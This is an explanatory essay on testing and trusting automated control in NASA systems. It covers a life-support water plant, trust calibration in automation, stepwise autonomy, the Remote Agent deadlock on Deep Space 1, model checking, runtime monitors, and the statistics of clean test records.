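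Ageing equipment can also make correct software look faulty. Some devices in the water plant were slow even when new; the post-processor's oxygen concentrator took a minute and a half to start. As the test went on, devices often needed several seconds longer, and the software reported a failure when its time limit expired. The engineers called this activation drift and became good at recognising it. Someone who runs a device on its own and times it can tell whether it is slow or has failed, and then either repair it or extend the time limit.

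Replacing parts creates similar work. A new sensor needs its own equation, and a new computer may have its cables connected in the wrong order. Since the controls team had to replace almost every computer it used, commands that worked only during the original build-up would have been of limited use.

### Whether simulation can replace manual commands

Engineers might avoid much of this testing if they could do it in simulation beforehand, and the water test provides some support for this. Before any hardware existed, the controls team wrote "virtual skills", which connected the sequencer to a simulation of the expected equipment. The programmers showed the simulated subsystem to the water engineers on a laptop and revised the control design with them. After the plant was running, they still tried new procedures on virtual skills in their own laboratory before installing them.

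Simulation can also find faults that people miss when they test one part at a time. *Using Hybrid Modeling for Testing Intelligent Software for Lunar-Mars Closed Life Support* (Malin, 1999) describes tests of the gas-transfer software for the 1997 chamber. The software's developers had already tested the separate pieces of code and their integration with the hardware. The simulation then ran the sequencer through long scenarios at about 20 times real speed, with a model replacing the lower software tier and the hardware.

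The most interesting fault involved the carbon dioxide supply for the wheat. The gas normally came from a storage tank, and when the tank ran low, the software usually switched to the building's own supply, as intended. But if the carbon dioxide in the plant chamber had also fallen below its first warning level, the software left the source unchanged and handed control to a local controller in the chamber. That controller started a backup injection system that drew on the same depleted tank, so the carbon dioxide level in the chamber continued to fall.

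Malin thinks that conventional testing would probably have missed this fault, because it required a sequence of interactions between several devices and controllers that a tester would have trouble imagining. She seems to be right, since someone who commanded the tank valve, the backup injector and the building supply separately would have found that all of them worked. Manual commands are good for locating a fault within a part, but they are a poor way to find problems caused by interactions between working parts.

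Malin, Flores and colleagues later connected the water plant's control software to a simulated biological processor, removing only some user interface code. The software controlled the simulated water level correctly and shut the unit down when the level became too high or too low. Simulation also let them plan tests of failures that would be too dangerous or expensive to cause in the real plant.

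Their model had large gaps, however. It left out the bacteria's initial growth and used simple linear equations for their consumption of waste. Malin, Flores and colleagues acknowledge that some laboratory failures had resulted from the bacteria's sensitivity to their environment, which the model could not reproduce. It probably would not have predicted the power supply that kept resetting the plant's computers either. Engineers can add such faults to a model only after somebody has found them. Much faster computers now let a team run many more scenarios, but this does not help with a failure that nobody has modelled.

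The simulation also needed manual commands. Before connecting it to the control software, Malin, Flores and colleagues checked the model by operating it from on-screen panels with switches and sensor readings. They had the same reason as the people testing the real plant. If they had connected two untested pieces of software and the water level had risen unexpectedly, they would not have known which one was wrong.

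Real equipment can fill some of the gaps. A hardware-in-the-loop rig connects actual components to a simulation of everything else, so that a test includes real wiring, motors and delays. A more expensive option is to build a complete duplicate. *The Limitations of Simulation in Space*, an article on the website of the investment firm General Catalyst, describes NASA's Earth-based duplicate of InSight, a lander that reached Mars in November 2018. The team that developed InSight's robotic arm practised the first five days on Mars by operating the duplicate remotely. They did not let themselves flip switches on it, because they could not do that on Mars. This was good practice for operating the lander, but a duplicate on Earth cannot have every fault that the original will develop, so a sensor that drifts on Mars has to be tested there.

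Automated test scripts are a better substitute for manual commands. A script can operate every valve in a plant at any hour, timing each movement and recording the readings, without missing any. But it must be able to command each valve individually. The argument at the start of this section therefore shows that low-level commands are necessary, but not that a person must send each one.

Fault-finding programs can also take over some of the reasoning. Dorais and colleagues describe software that compares sensor readings with a model of the system to find the most likely cause of a problem. If a sensor showed low tank pressure, the software might infer from other sensors that the pressure was normal, recommend closing a valve or resetting the pump's circuit breaker, or prompt a crew member to check for a leak. With enough sensors, such a program could handle most rows of the stuck-valve table.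 It would have more difficulty during build-up, when the engineers are still finding out whether the model matches the plant. For example, if someone has swapped the cables of two valves, a program that relies on the drawings may identify the wrong part as the cause.

People are hardest to replace when new hardware is first tested, when the model doesn't cover a fault, and when a check requires somebody to look at or touch the equipment. Routine tests of known parts are much easier to automate.

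### The danger of leaving test commands in place

Anyone who can command a single valve can also operate it at the wrong moment. For instance, a person who turned only the reverse osmosis unit's main valve could skip the purge step that relieved the pressure downstream. Malin, Flores and colleagues point out that the order of valve and pump operations matters even when the final flow is the same. Two sequences can leave different pressures trapped behind closed valves, and one sequence may open a relief valve unexpectedly. They note that operators can find these trapped pressures hard to understand.

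Testers can also forget to undo their manual commands. If someone started the water plant's condensate pump by hand and went to lunch, and the software did not intervene, the pump could push air into the ion exchange beds, as it once did after a software crash. The rule from the 1997 test has a drawback here, because it also keeps the software from overriding mistaken manual commands.

These risks may grow as the automation improves. Bonasso and colleagues expect that people who spend little time at a control console will tend to forget how to use it. Someone who needs to turn a valve by hand may not have done so for a year, and may be doing it because something has already gone wrong. Remote access would also require ways to check who was sending a command and whether that person had permission, handle conflicting commands from two authorised people, and promptly report the result to someone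 who could not see the equipment.

Removing the test commands once a system is in service would make calibration and repair harder. About halfway through the water test, well after the first three months of operation, staff still had to clear the biological processor's tubes by hand. It is more practical to keep the commands and have the software continue to check what people do. In a scenario for a Mars base, Dorais and colleagues imagine control software that warns the crew if they start to remove the wick from an evaporator that is still on. They also want a rover under manual control to prevent its operator from accidentally draining the batteries or tipping it over. Such protections can interfere with a legitimate test, so designers also need rules for suspending them.

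The water plant took commands only from inside the laboratory, so anyone who operated a valve could at least walk over and look at the plant.

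## How operators gain the confidence to leave a system alone

An engineer who goes home for the night cannot check the plant in person, so leaving it takes some confidence in the controls. A system's reliability is how often it performs a given task correctly under given conditions. Operators may have more or less confidence in the system than its reliability warrants. Their trust is calibrated when their confidence matches the system's reliability on the task in question.

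In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people rely on machines, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but run the plant by hand because the controller takes too long to set up, or distrust it but use it anyway because she has too much else to do. A manager therefore can't tell how much the staff trust a system just from how often they use it.

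The standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See connect misuse with overtrust and disuse with distrust. One of their examples of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for at least a day. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

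Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because designers ignore how rare the real event is. Suppose a leak occurs once in 10,000 hours, and an alarm that checks every hour detects 99% of leaks but also goes off in 1% of the hours without one. In 10,000 hours it will give about 100 false alarms and one real one. Staff who ignore this alarm are responding sensibly to its record, even though its designer could truthfully describe it as 99% accurate.

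Trust can also suit a system as a whole without suiting its individual parts. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely trust follows the capabilities of a particular function at a particular time. An operator whose trust has low specificity might trust a whole water plant moderately, when its pump control deserves more trust and its leak alarm much less. But in experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

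Testers seldom measure any of this. In *T&E of Autonomous Systems*, a presentation to military test engineers, Strausberger (2017) argues that testers should evaluate both overtrust and undertrust when they plan tests. He does not specify what should count as a pass, or whether development testers, operational testers or trainers should do the evaluation.

### How one test record can mislead in both directions

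Suppose an automatic controller has run a water plant for 200 nights. It failed on four of the first 30. The engineers traced all four failures to a loose connector and replaced it, and the controller ran for the next 170 nights without a failure. Ana was on duty during the first month, and Ben joined after the repair.

Ana still runs the pumps by hand at night. Lee and See report that people who first meet automation when it is unreliable continue to trust it less after it improves, and that its worst behaviour tends to influence trust most. If the connector was the cause, the four failures are poor evidence about the repaired controller, and Ana is too wary.

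Ben plans to leave the plant alone all winter. He has seen it run for 170 nights without a failure, but a plant with a modest failure rate could produce the same record. If the chance of a failure is *p* each night, and the nights are independent, the probability of 170 good nights in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁷⁰, which is above 5% for any *p* up to about 1.7%. At a rate of 1.7%, Ben should expect about two failures in a winter of 120 nights. He might accept this if a failure only delays the water, but not if it kills the bacteria. And if the 170 nights ran from spring to autumn, they didn't test how the plant runs when pipes freeze.

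Time alone might be expected to cure Ana's wariness. According to Lee and See, a first-order differential equation can describe how trust changes after a fault or a repair. The simplest such equation is:

d*T*/d*t* = (*P* − *T*) / *τ*

*T* is the current level of trust, *P* is the level that the system's present performance would eventually produce, and *τ* is a time constant that differs between people and situations. The gap between *T* and *P* shrinks by about 63% in each period of length *τ*. If *τ* were ten nights for Ana, 5% of the gap would remain a month after the repair. In one set of experiments, a time-series model of this type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

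But the equation assumes that Ana can see how the controller performs, and she can't while she runs the pumps herself. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust often fails to recover fully. People don't use automation they distrust, so they learn nothing that might change their minds. Ben has the opposite problem. People check highly trusted automation less often, so he may miss small faults that ought to worry him.

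A partial remedy is for Ana to operate the pumps while the controller logs the commands it would have sent. She could judge from the log whether those commands were sensible, but not how the plant would have responded to them.

### What builds confidence and what counts as evidence

Freed and colleagues think a long record of use is perhaps the most effective source of trust in complex software, especially if many separate users have applied it to different jobs. Engineers then have time to find faults and try alternatives, and more people become familiar with the software. The researchers' own 3T software had run in life-support tests for four years before the water test, but each test had a different team of users, so no team built up experience across tests.

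A system's record of use is direct evidence of its reliability, at least for the conditions the record covers and the version that produced it. Reputation also gives people confidence in a system, but it is weaker evidence. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

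Operators also gain confidence when they can see why a system acted as it did. In the water plant, the engineers could open a description of the control logic from the same display that showed tank levels and pump speeds. Such explanations reassure people even if nobody checks them, but they help to establish reliability only if somebody uses them to check the system. For example, if the display shows that the software stopped a pump because a tank was nearly empty, an engineer can look at the tank.

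Automation can also remove evidence that people used to have. Lee and See quote an operator who once judged a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable when computer control moved him away from it. His discomfort was reasonable if the new screens left out something he used to hear.

An operator's trust in a system can depend more on understanding a fault than on the fault's size. In laboratory studies, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error. Operators can correct for a constant error if they know about it, for example by subtracting ten degrees from a gauge that always reads ten degrees too high.

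Being able to intervene makes people comfortable, but it is not evidence that the automation is reliable. An abort button doesn't change how often the software makes mistakes, and it reduces the harm they cause only if somebody notices the mistake and presses the button at the right moment.

Quick correction of faults gives operators evidence about the people who maintain the system. Freed and colleagues believe that the ease with which the controls team could modify the software helped to win the water team's trust. A team that fixes a fault within a day shows that it is competent and attentive, so operators have good reason to expect help with the next one. They gain reason to trust the repaired software only as it runs without the fault returning. Software that is easy to repair is usually also easy to break, and each correction creates a new version with a shorter operating record.

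Freed and colleagues' account of what built the water team's trust should carry limited weight. It covers one project, several of its authors had worked on 3T, and nobody measured the team's trust. The record, the displays, the manual commands and the repairs were present together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

### Granting freedom in small steps

Freed and colleagues propose that mission managers start with the traditional list of timed commands and extend a system's freedom gradually. The table applies their steps to an imaginary rover ordered to drive to a rock, photograph it at 11:00 and send the data home at noon.

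| Freedom added | What the rover might then do | What people newly need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Take the photograph when the drive ends, even if that is 11:20 | Whether a delay leaves enough power and daylight |
| Order | Send its data first, because a relay satellite is overhead | Whether a later action depended on an earlier one |
| Method | Drive round the left side of a boulder instead of the right | Whether every available method is safe |
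| Goals | Give up the photograph to save power for a soil sample | Whether its priorities match those of the scientists |
| Interruption | Break off the drive to film a dust devil, then stow the camera and drive on | Whether it can safely resume a half-finished task |

Freed and colleagues write that with each step toward autonomy, a system becomes less predictable but more adaptive. Small steps let autonomy increase gradually as trust grows. Asking managers for large "leaps of faith" instead has had little success in spaceflight.

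The claim is plausible because a rover that can adjust only its timing can do limited damage, and its managers can watch how it uses that freedom before granting more. After a fault, they can go back one step without giving up the automation. Ana could similarly let the controller adjust the pump speeds at night while she still decides when to start and stop the pumps.

Some steps are larger than others, however. Ten actions in a fixed order make one sequence to test, but if the software can put them in any order, there are 3,628,800. Practical constraints would rule out most of these, but engineers still could not test the rest one by one. Success at one step is also weak evidence of success at the next. A thousand photographs started at sensible times do not show that a rover can choose well which photograph to give up. Letting it choose its goals therefore still requires either some faith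 or separate tests of how it sets priorities.

Freed and colleagues caution in a footnote that the increments needed to gain trust should not be expected to bring continuous benefits, such as lower costs. An earlier draft of the paper, *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems*, makes the stronger claim that partial automation may cost more than the original arrangement until it passes a threshold, such as when a system no longer needs an interface between the spacecraft and the ground.

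During the early steps of the stepwise approach, the organisation pays for the new software and for most of the staff who did the work before. A manager who judges each step by its savings may therefore cancel the programme just before it becomes worthwhile. It would be more sensible to treat the early steps as spending on evidence, and to decide beforehand how much that evidence is worth.

### Confidence in spacecraft and rovers

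Mission managers can also limit what they have to lose. The Autonomous Sciencecraft was an experimental program that let NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite analyse images on board and choose what to photograph next. Freed and colleagues report that NASA allowed the program on the satellite only after its main mission had finished.

In the table's terms, this gave the software a lot of freedom, because it could choose among goals. But little was at risk, since the satellite had already done the work NASA built it for. The managers of Deep Space 1 similarly limited Remote Agent to two non-critical weeks. A satellite at the end of its mission is a good place for software to build a record, because the software must work with real sensors, radiation and communication gaps. That record is weaker evidence of how the software would handle a critical moment such as a landing, which allows no second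 attempt.

More recently, Smith, Mott and Williams (2024) interviewed five space robotics professionals in November 2023 for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. Each worked for a different company, and most were former engineers who had become project managers or executives. Several planned to run new robots with little autonomy at first and increase it after testing them in space. One expected to use data from a heavily supervised first mission to build some of the algorithms for later ones. Under that plan, the first mission would help operators build the automation as well as gain the confidence to use it.

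Some interviewees trusted human operators less than autonomous systems because they could not predict what a person would do under pressure. One feared that operators would use up the propellant by "grabbing the stick and going haywire", but also thought that many people in the space community had a false sense of security about autonomy.

The interviewees disagreed about whether autonomy is worth its cost, which fits Freed and colleagues' caveat. One complained of "spending $100 to save a nickel" on autonomy, while another expected that building it into satellite-servicing robots now would pay off well later. Both could be right, since a capability that is too expensive for one mission may be affordable if twenty missions share the cost.

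In a newer case, an AI model planned the drives of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars for 8 and 10 December 2025, according to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover. The model used orbital images and terrain data to identify hazards and set the waypoints for a route, a job that human rover planners normally do. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

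The check was strong evidence that the rover could carry out the commands, but weaker evidence about the ground, because a simulated wheel sinks into sand only as far as the terrain model predicts. The two successful drives add little statistical evidence. By the formula for Ben's plant, even if each drive had a 75% chance of failing, the probability of two successes in a row would be above 5%. The engineers therefore had to base their confidence mostly on checking each plan, which they could do because the model had finished planning before the rover moved. Engineers cannot check plans this way when software chooses the route on board while driving.

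People also still chose the goals, while the AI model chose a method, the third step in the table. The phrase "AI-planned" might therefore suggest more freedom than the model had.

Interviews with ten Mars rover operators by Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, suggest that handing over the goals would be much harder. On a normal planning day, scientists with competing interests negotiate over what the rover should do, while engineers run simulations to see what is feasible. The scientists start with rough ideas and work out what they want over several rounds, so they could not give planning software a complete list of priorities at the beginning. Chan and colleagues expect operators to trust a planning system more if it analyses risks accurately, explains them clearly and recognises the larger aims of the mission, though they did not test this.

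### Habit, job protection or risk

People who insist on being present may have reasons that have little to do with risk, such as habit or a wish to protect their jobs. Smith and colleagues found some support for habit as an explanation. One interviewee said that people in the industry were "used to humans in the loop" and would want to feel that they could take back control, even though this did not improve safety. This interviewee's company let people abort the system's operations to increase trust, although an abort at the wrong time could increase the danger. On another project, astronauts received tasks that did not need a human so that they would feel involved during a long mission.

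Laboratory research also supports the habit explanation. Lee and See describe a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. A difference in reliability can't explain why they preferred to do the task themselves.

The interviews are weak evidence of operators' motives, however. Most of the interviewees were managers describing other people's attitudes, and some worked for companies that were developing autonomy. None of the reported comments directly concern job protection, although interviewees did discuss the cost of hiring and training staff. Smith and colleagues warn that companies may use autonomy to cut those costs. Employers who call human presence a mere habit and operators who call it essential may both have a financial interest in saying so.

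Operators may also want to be present because they expect to take the blame. Lee and See mention a study in which people delegated control differently to an automatic controller than to what they believed was another person. This may be because people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but bear all of it when they delegate to a machine. An operator who feels solely responsible may reasonably want to watch even a system that rarely fails.

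Asking people about their motives is unlikely to settle the matter. Other evidence would be more useful:

- What interventions achieved. Engineers can log every intervention and use a simulation to estimate what the system would have done otherwise. If interventions seldom prevented harm and sometimes caused it, the case for presence is weak. For rare disasters, though, years without a useful intervention may mean little.
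- Whether the demand follows the risk. A concern about risk should ease when a fault is repaired and return when new equipment arrives. The NASA water team required someone to attend overnight at the beginning of its test and dropped the requirement once the system had run for a while, which fits a concern about risk. Someone who demands the same staffing for a harmless test as for a dangerous one is more likely to be following a habit.
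- Whether people can say what would change their minds. An operator who asks for 90 nights without a failure has set a condition that the system can meet. If the system meets it and the operator then asks for 180 without giving a new reason, risk is a less convincing explanation.
- Whether a job guarantee makes a difference. If managers promise in writing that nobody will lose work or pay, and the objections disappear, jobs were probably the main concern. If the objections remain, they may come from risk, habit or fear of blame.

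These tests identify motives, but a person with a poor motive can still be right about the danger. A night operator who fears for his job may be the only one who knows that a certain valve sticks in cold weather. The valve is easy to check, whatever his reasons for mentioning it.

Keeping people involved for reasons other than risk can also be legitimate. Giving astronauts something to do on a long voyage may be good for them, and a mission can openly budget for it, but recording such a task as a safety measure is a mistake. *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics* (2024), a shorter report on the same five interviews, concludes that it can be important for people to retain control so that they feel involved and can trust their tools, even if this increases the risk of human error. A manager who keeps people in control for these reasons should weigh the added risk against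 the benefit.

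## What assurance requires from people

Operators can gain confidence in a system by working beside it, but a regulator, an insurer or a distant mission manager usually has to judge it from documents. They need both the test record and an argument that connects it to future use. Someone has to show that the conditions will be similar, that later changes to the software don't matter, that the test lasted long enough, and that a failure in an untested situation would do limited harm.

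NASA's water plant had a good record, but engineers were at hand to revise the software and check on the plant. A team that wanted to install the same software on a Moon base would have to explain why that record was still relevant without those engineers nearby.

### How much a clean record can prove

The reasoning about Ben's 170 nights without a failure also gives a general formula. If a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of *λ* failures an hour, the probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*λn*). Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

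e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A higher rate would have made the clean record even less likely, so the record is good evidence against any rate above 3/*n*, but not evidence that the rate is zero.

Ninety days contain 2,160 hours, so 90 days without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/2,160 per hour, or about one failure in 720 hours. An operator who asks for 90 such days is therefore asking for evidence that the system fails no more than about once a month. Showing that it fails less often requires a longer test, which soon exceeds the length of most projects.

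| Highest failure rate the record leaves open | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|
| One in 720 hours | 2,160 hours (90 days) |
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours (3.4 years) |
| One in 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 hours (342 years) |

If the system fails once during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and supporting the claim of one failure in 10,000 hours requires roughly 47,000 hours of testing.

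Running thirty copies at once would supply 30,000 hours in six weeks, but that may be too short for faults that develop slowly, such as the memory leaks and worn pumps in the water plant. The copies may also fail together, for example on the first icy morning after all thirty have passed in mild weather. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to have identical failure modes.

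Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have had to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed about twelve and a half years. Robotaxi fleets are now far larger than that and can cover the distance sooner, but the formula still applies, and a major change to the driving software makes the earlier miles weaker evidence.

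The rule of three assumes that the test is a fair sample of future use, so more hours of testing do not help if the test conditions do not represent that use. Sparrow and colleagues, in a report for the US Department of Defense, argue that testers cannot draw such a sample for a complex autonomous system. Its choices depend on combinations of sensor inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions, and nobody knows how often each combination will occur. They exempt simple devices such as anti-lock brakes, which compare a sensor reading with a threshold and which engineers can test in the usual way.

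For the harder systems, Sparrow and colleagues recommend an assurance argument that uses all the available information as evidence. Engineers already work this way with explosives, because the permitted chance of a catastrophic failure is typically below one in a million, which is too low to demonstrate directly through trials. Sparrow and colleagues also want testers to look inside the software and find out whether a bad decision came from poor perception, poor reasoning or a poor choice between actions. When a Tesla on its semi-autonomous setting drives into the back of a parked fire engine, testers cannot tell from the collision alone whether the cause was a broken part, a software defect or a deliberate design compromise.

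### The Remote Agent experiment

Remote Agent, the control software that flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, passed a long series of tests and then stopped working within a day of taking control. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) is the developers' account.

The software had three main parts. A planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke the tasks into commands and carried them out. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware, identified faults and suggested ways to work around them. In flight, people gave the software only two goals: to spend an hour a day on navigation and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

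Remote Agent was designed to need little human involvement. In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, Doug Bernard, who managed Remote Agent at JPL, looked forward to missions that had once seemed "too dependent on teams of Earth-bound controllers". From late 1995 his colleagues worked within the team that wrote the probe's flight software, and they expected Remote Agent to be part of that software. In March 1997 the probe's project overhauled the flight software, adopted that of an earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder, and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days. By then development had cost $5 million, and the experiment cost another $3 million.

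A spacecraft fault and preparations for an asteroid encounter shortened the trial further. Freed gives its length as two weeks, but Bernard and colleagues describe a three-week window in May 1999, of which only one week remained. Remote Agent controlled the probe for little more than a day in total during that week.

People could choose how much to delegate. Before the flight, Dorais and colleagues described four modes of control.

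| Mode | What people on Earth supply | What the software works out |
|---|---|---|
| Ground sequences | A traditional list of commands | Nothing beyond carrying out the list |
| Conditional sequences | Commands that depend on conditions on board | Which commands apply, and how to recover from faults |
| Plan with ground commands | Individual commands while a plan is running | How to carry out the plan alongside those commands |
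| Full autonomy | Goals, in advance | The plan, its execution, and new plans when needed |

The final report divides the same range into six levels. At one level, for example, the executive runs a plan written by people, while at another the planner completes a plan that people have left partly unfinished. The team intended to begin with a 12-hour trial of a plan written on Earth, then let the software do the planning. When the spacecraft fault used up a week, the managers skipped the trial. Bernard and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the managers had become confident in the software. It probably is, but the schedule had also become tighter, and the managers had received no new evidence about the software.

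The engineers had made the experiment fairly safe for the spacecraft by letting a single command, from Earth or from the probe's ordinary fault protection, switch Remote Agent off. They also ran 269 tests of the planner on ordinary workstations and more than 300 tests on low-fidelity simulators, and repeated both sets for six versions of the software. The most realistic equipment ran no faster than real time and other teams needed it, so the engineers ran only two tests on the final, most faithful testbed.

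Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday 17 May. Almost at once, the planner began searching far more possibilities than it had in an apparently identical test the day before. The developers were uneasy, and later admitted that their discomfort matched the objections of autonomy's critics. The planner found a correct plan anyway. The team eventually discovered that the navigation file on the spacecraft listed different asteroids from the file on the ground.

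At about seven on Tuesday morning, the ground team noticed that Remote Agent had not shut off the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the software still seemed to be running. The engineers used the software's low-level commands to collect information and then stopped the experiment. They had found the cause by late afternoon.

Two tasks in the executive had become deadlocked, each waiting for the other. Before going to sleep to wait for a signal, one task checked a counter that rose with each signal, and slept only if the counter had not changed. This was meant to keep it from missing a signal that had already arrived. But a signal could arrive between the check and the sleep, and the task would miss it. The other task would not send another signal until it heard from the sleeping one, so neither could continue.

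The two tasks had gone through this exchange thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. By the rule of three, 300 hours without a failure are consistent with a rate as high as one failure in 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a failure in the first 20 hours of flight would be 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. The deadlock should not have astonished anyone, even if flight conditions had matched those in the tests, and small differences in timing may have made it more likely.

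The developers wrote a repair the same day. They also designed a six-hour trial to cover the remaining objectives, and built and tested it overnight in about ten hours. On Wednesday the project's managers accepted the new trial but rejected the repair because it had not had enough testing. They judged the deadlock very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the developers prepared a procedure in case it did.

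The second trial, on Friday, also had a fault. A message about the engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so the software's record of that state was wrong from then on, though this proved harmless. The software also handled a series of simulated failures. JPL reports that it correctly attributed one failure to a sensor rather than to the device the sensor was measuring, and switched to other thrusters when one appeared to be stuck.

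Bernard and colleagues conclude that Remote Agent met 100% of its objectives. Those objectives were to demonstrate abilities, such as making a plan on board or recovering from a simulated fault. Meeting them once showed that the software could do these things, but gave little evidence of how reliably it would do them over a whole mission. People also had to do much more than set two goals. They had to notice that a command never came, find out why, write a new trial and decide which version of the software to trust.

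### What model checking found before the flight

Two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues, a separate group at NASA's Ames Research Center, had found the same kind of error by model checking another part of the executive. Ordinary tests cover only some of the possible orders of events, and testers have little control over which ones.

The group spent about twelve person-weeks reducing some 3,000 lines of the executive to a 500-line model. It then checked whether tasks always released everything they had reserved before ending, and whether the software stopped a task when a condition the task relied on no longer held. The checking took about a week and revealed five errors, four of them caused by simultaneous tasks interfering with each other. One error was that other tasks could interfere between a task checking a counter and going to sleep. The group suggested putting both steps in a critical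 section, which is code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

The deadlock in flight came from code the developers wrote after this check ended. Havelund and colleagues explain that they were evaluating the method and had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole executive. Freed cites a follow-up study which found that more automated tools would very likely have caught the error before launch. That is plausible, but somebody would still have had to decide to check the new code.

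After the flight, the Ames group tested how quickly it could find the deadlock without the developers' help. Some members read the code on a Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a model from these lines, and by Sunday morning the model checker had reproduced the deadlock. The group knew that an error existed, knew roughly where to look and had seen the pattern before, so finding an unsuspected error would probably take longer.

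The method covers only the model and the properties that people choose. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that their informal simplifications could have removed real errors from the model. A proof that every task releases its reservations would not show whether the camera points at the right asteroid.

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a system while it runs and reacts when the system breaks a rule. The water plant's watchdog timers and the fault protection on Deep Space 1 were simple monitors. The engineers set Remote Agent to respond to faults slightly earlier than the fault protection would. If Remote Agent failed to fix a fault in time, the fault protection would shut it down and deal with the fault itself.

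Monitors work on the real system, so they can catch faults that a model leaves out. But a monitor checks only what is happening now, and it needs a rule to apply and a safe action to take. When Remote Agent deadlocked, the rest of the software looked healthy. A monitor could have caught the deadlock if someone had supplied the planned engine shutdown time and a limit on how late the shutdown could be.

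Engineers can also combine model checking with runtime analysis. Freed describes a controlled experiment on software for K9, a NASA prototype rover, in which model checking, runtime analysis and automatic inspection of the code each outperformed traditional testing in some way, especially at finding errors in how simultaneous tasks interact. The researchers then used model checking to generate every possible plan up to a certain size, and a monitor to check how the rover's software carried out each one.

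### Which parts of assurance software could take over

Before anyone can test a system for safety, someone has to decide what it is for and which harms count. Remote Agent's engineers reasoned that, because they could switch it off with one command, it could endanger the spacecraft only by using too many resources or by giving improper commands. They tested its use of resources with a script written to consume them. To find improper commands, specialists in each part of the spacecraft read records of what the software had done, and a program checked its commands against the flight rules.

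Software can help find hazards. It can work through far more combinations of component failures than a committee can, and Sparrow and colleagues want tools that search for situations in which a system decides badly. But such a search needs a definition of harm. Remote Agent's managers limited the engine to 12 hours of thrust so that the probe would stay on course for its asteroid. A program without information about the asteroid would have had no basis for flagging extra thrust as a problem. The definition of harm depends on the system's intended use, which people decide and can change.

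Checking that models match the hardware is easier to automate. The people who tested Remote Agent's planner assumed the spacecraft would never need more than 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. A program could have compared the assumption with measured turning times, and an even simpler one could have detected that the two asteroid files differed. Such comparisons need data, which may not exist until the hardware has run. Until then, the best source is usually someone who knows the equipment. The AI researchers wrote Remote Agent's models with help from spacecraft engineers and had to revise them many times. Bernard and colleagues recommend developing simpler modelling languages so that spacecraft experts can write the models themselves.

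Someone also has to judge whether the evidence is enough. In the last months before the flight, a board of senior team members considered every proposed change to Remote Agent. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10, even though many would have fixed known bugs. The board weighed a fault it understood against a repair that nobody would have time to test fully, and often chose to keep the fault and avoid the situation that triggered it.

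A program could do much of the preparation for such a board. It could confirm that every claim in a safety case has evidence behind it, that the tests used the current version and that a proof contains no mistakes. It could also apply a fixed standard more consistently than tired engineers. But the board's hardest choices depended on probabilities that nobody had measured. A program would have had to guess them too, and someone would have had to decide how far to trust its guesses.

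Some risk remains after all this work, and someone has to accept it. Remote Agent's planner could be asked for a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in its two-day trial. The team tested 88 carefully chosen cases and concluded that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of those seconds. It accepted this risk and wrote instructions for handling a failure. Software could have made the same decision using a rule such as "proceed if the chance of failure is below 1%". The case for leaving the decision to people rests on authority rather than skill. The project's managers were responsible for the spacecraft and stood to lose the asteroid encounter. When the risk falls on people outside the project, such as pedestrians, its managers have a weaker claim to accept it on their own, which is one reason for having regulators.

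Of the work that assurance requires from people, better software would least change the need to answer for the decision. A court cannot usefully fine a program, and an employer cannot deter others by dismissing one. Legislators could create some other arrangement, and a company can already answer for decisions that no single employee made. A serious objection is that the person who signs may not understand the evidence. A manager with an hour to read a 2,000-page safety case can exercise very little judgment. The signature then mainly ensures that there is somebody to blame, though independent reviewers and enough time can make it more meaningful.

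### What current rules and standards require

The US Department of Defense addresses several of these duties in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023. Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt to it. If they later change the software, they must repeat earlier tests, known as regression testing, to confirm that the change has not damaged critical safety features. Senior officials must review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the weapons are in an exempt category, such as some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles from attack.

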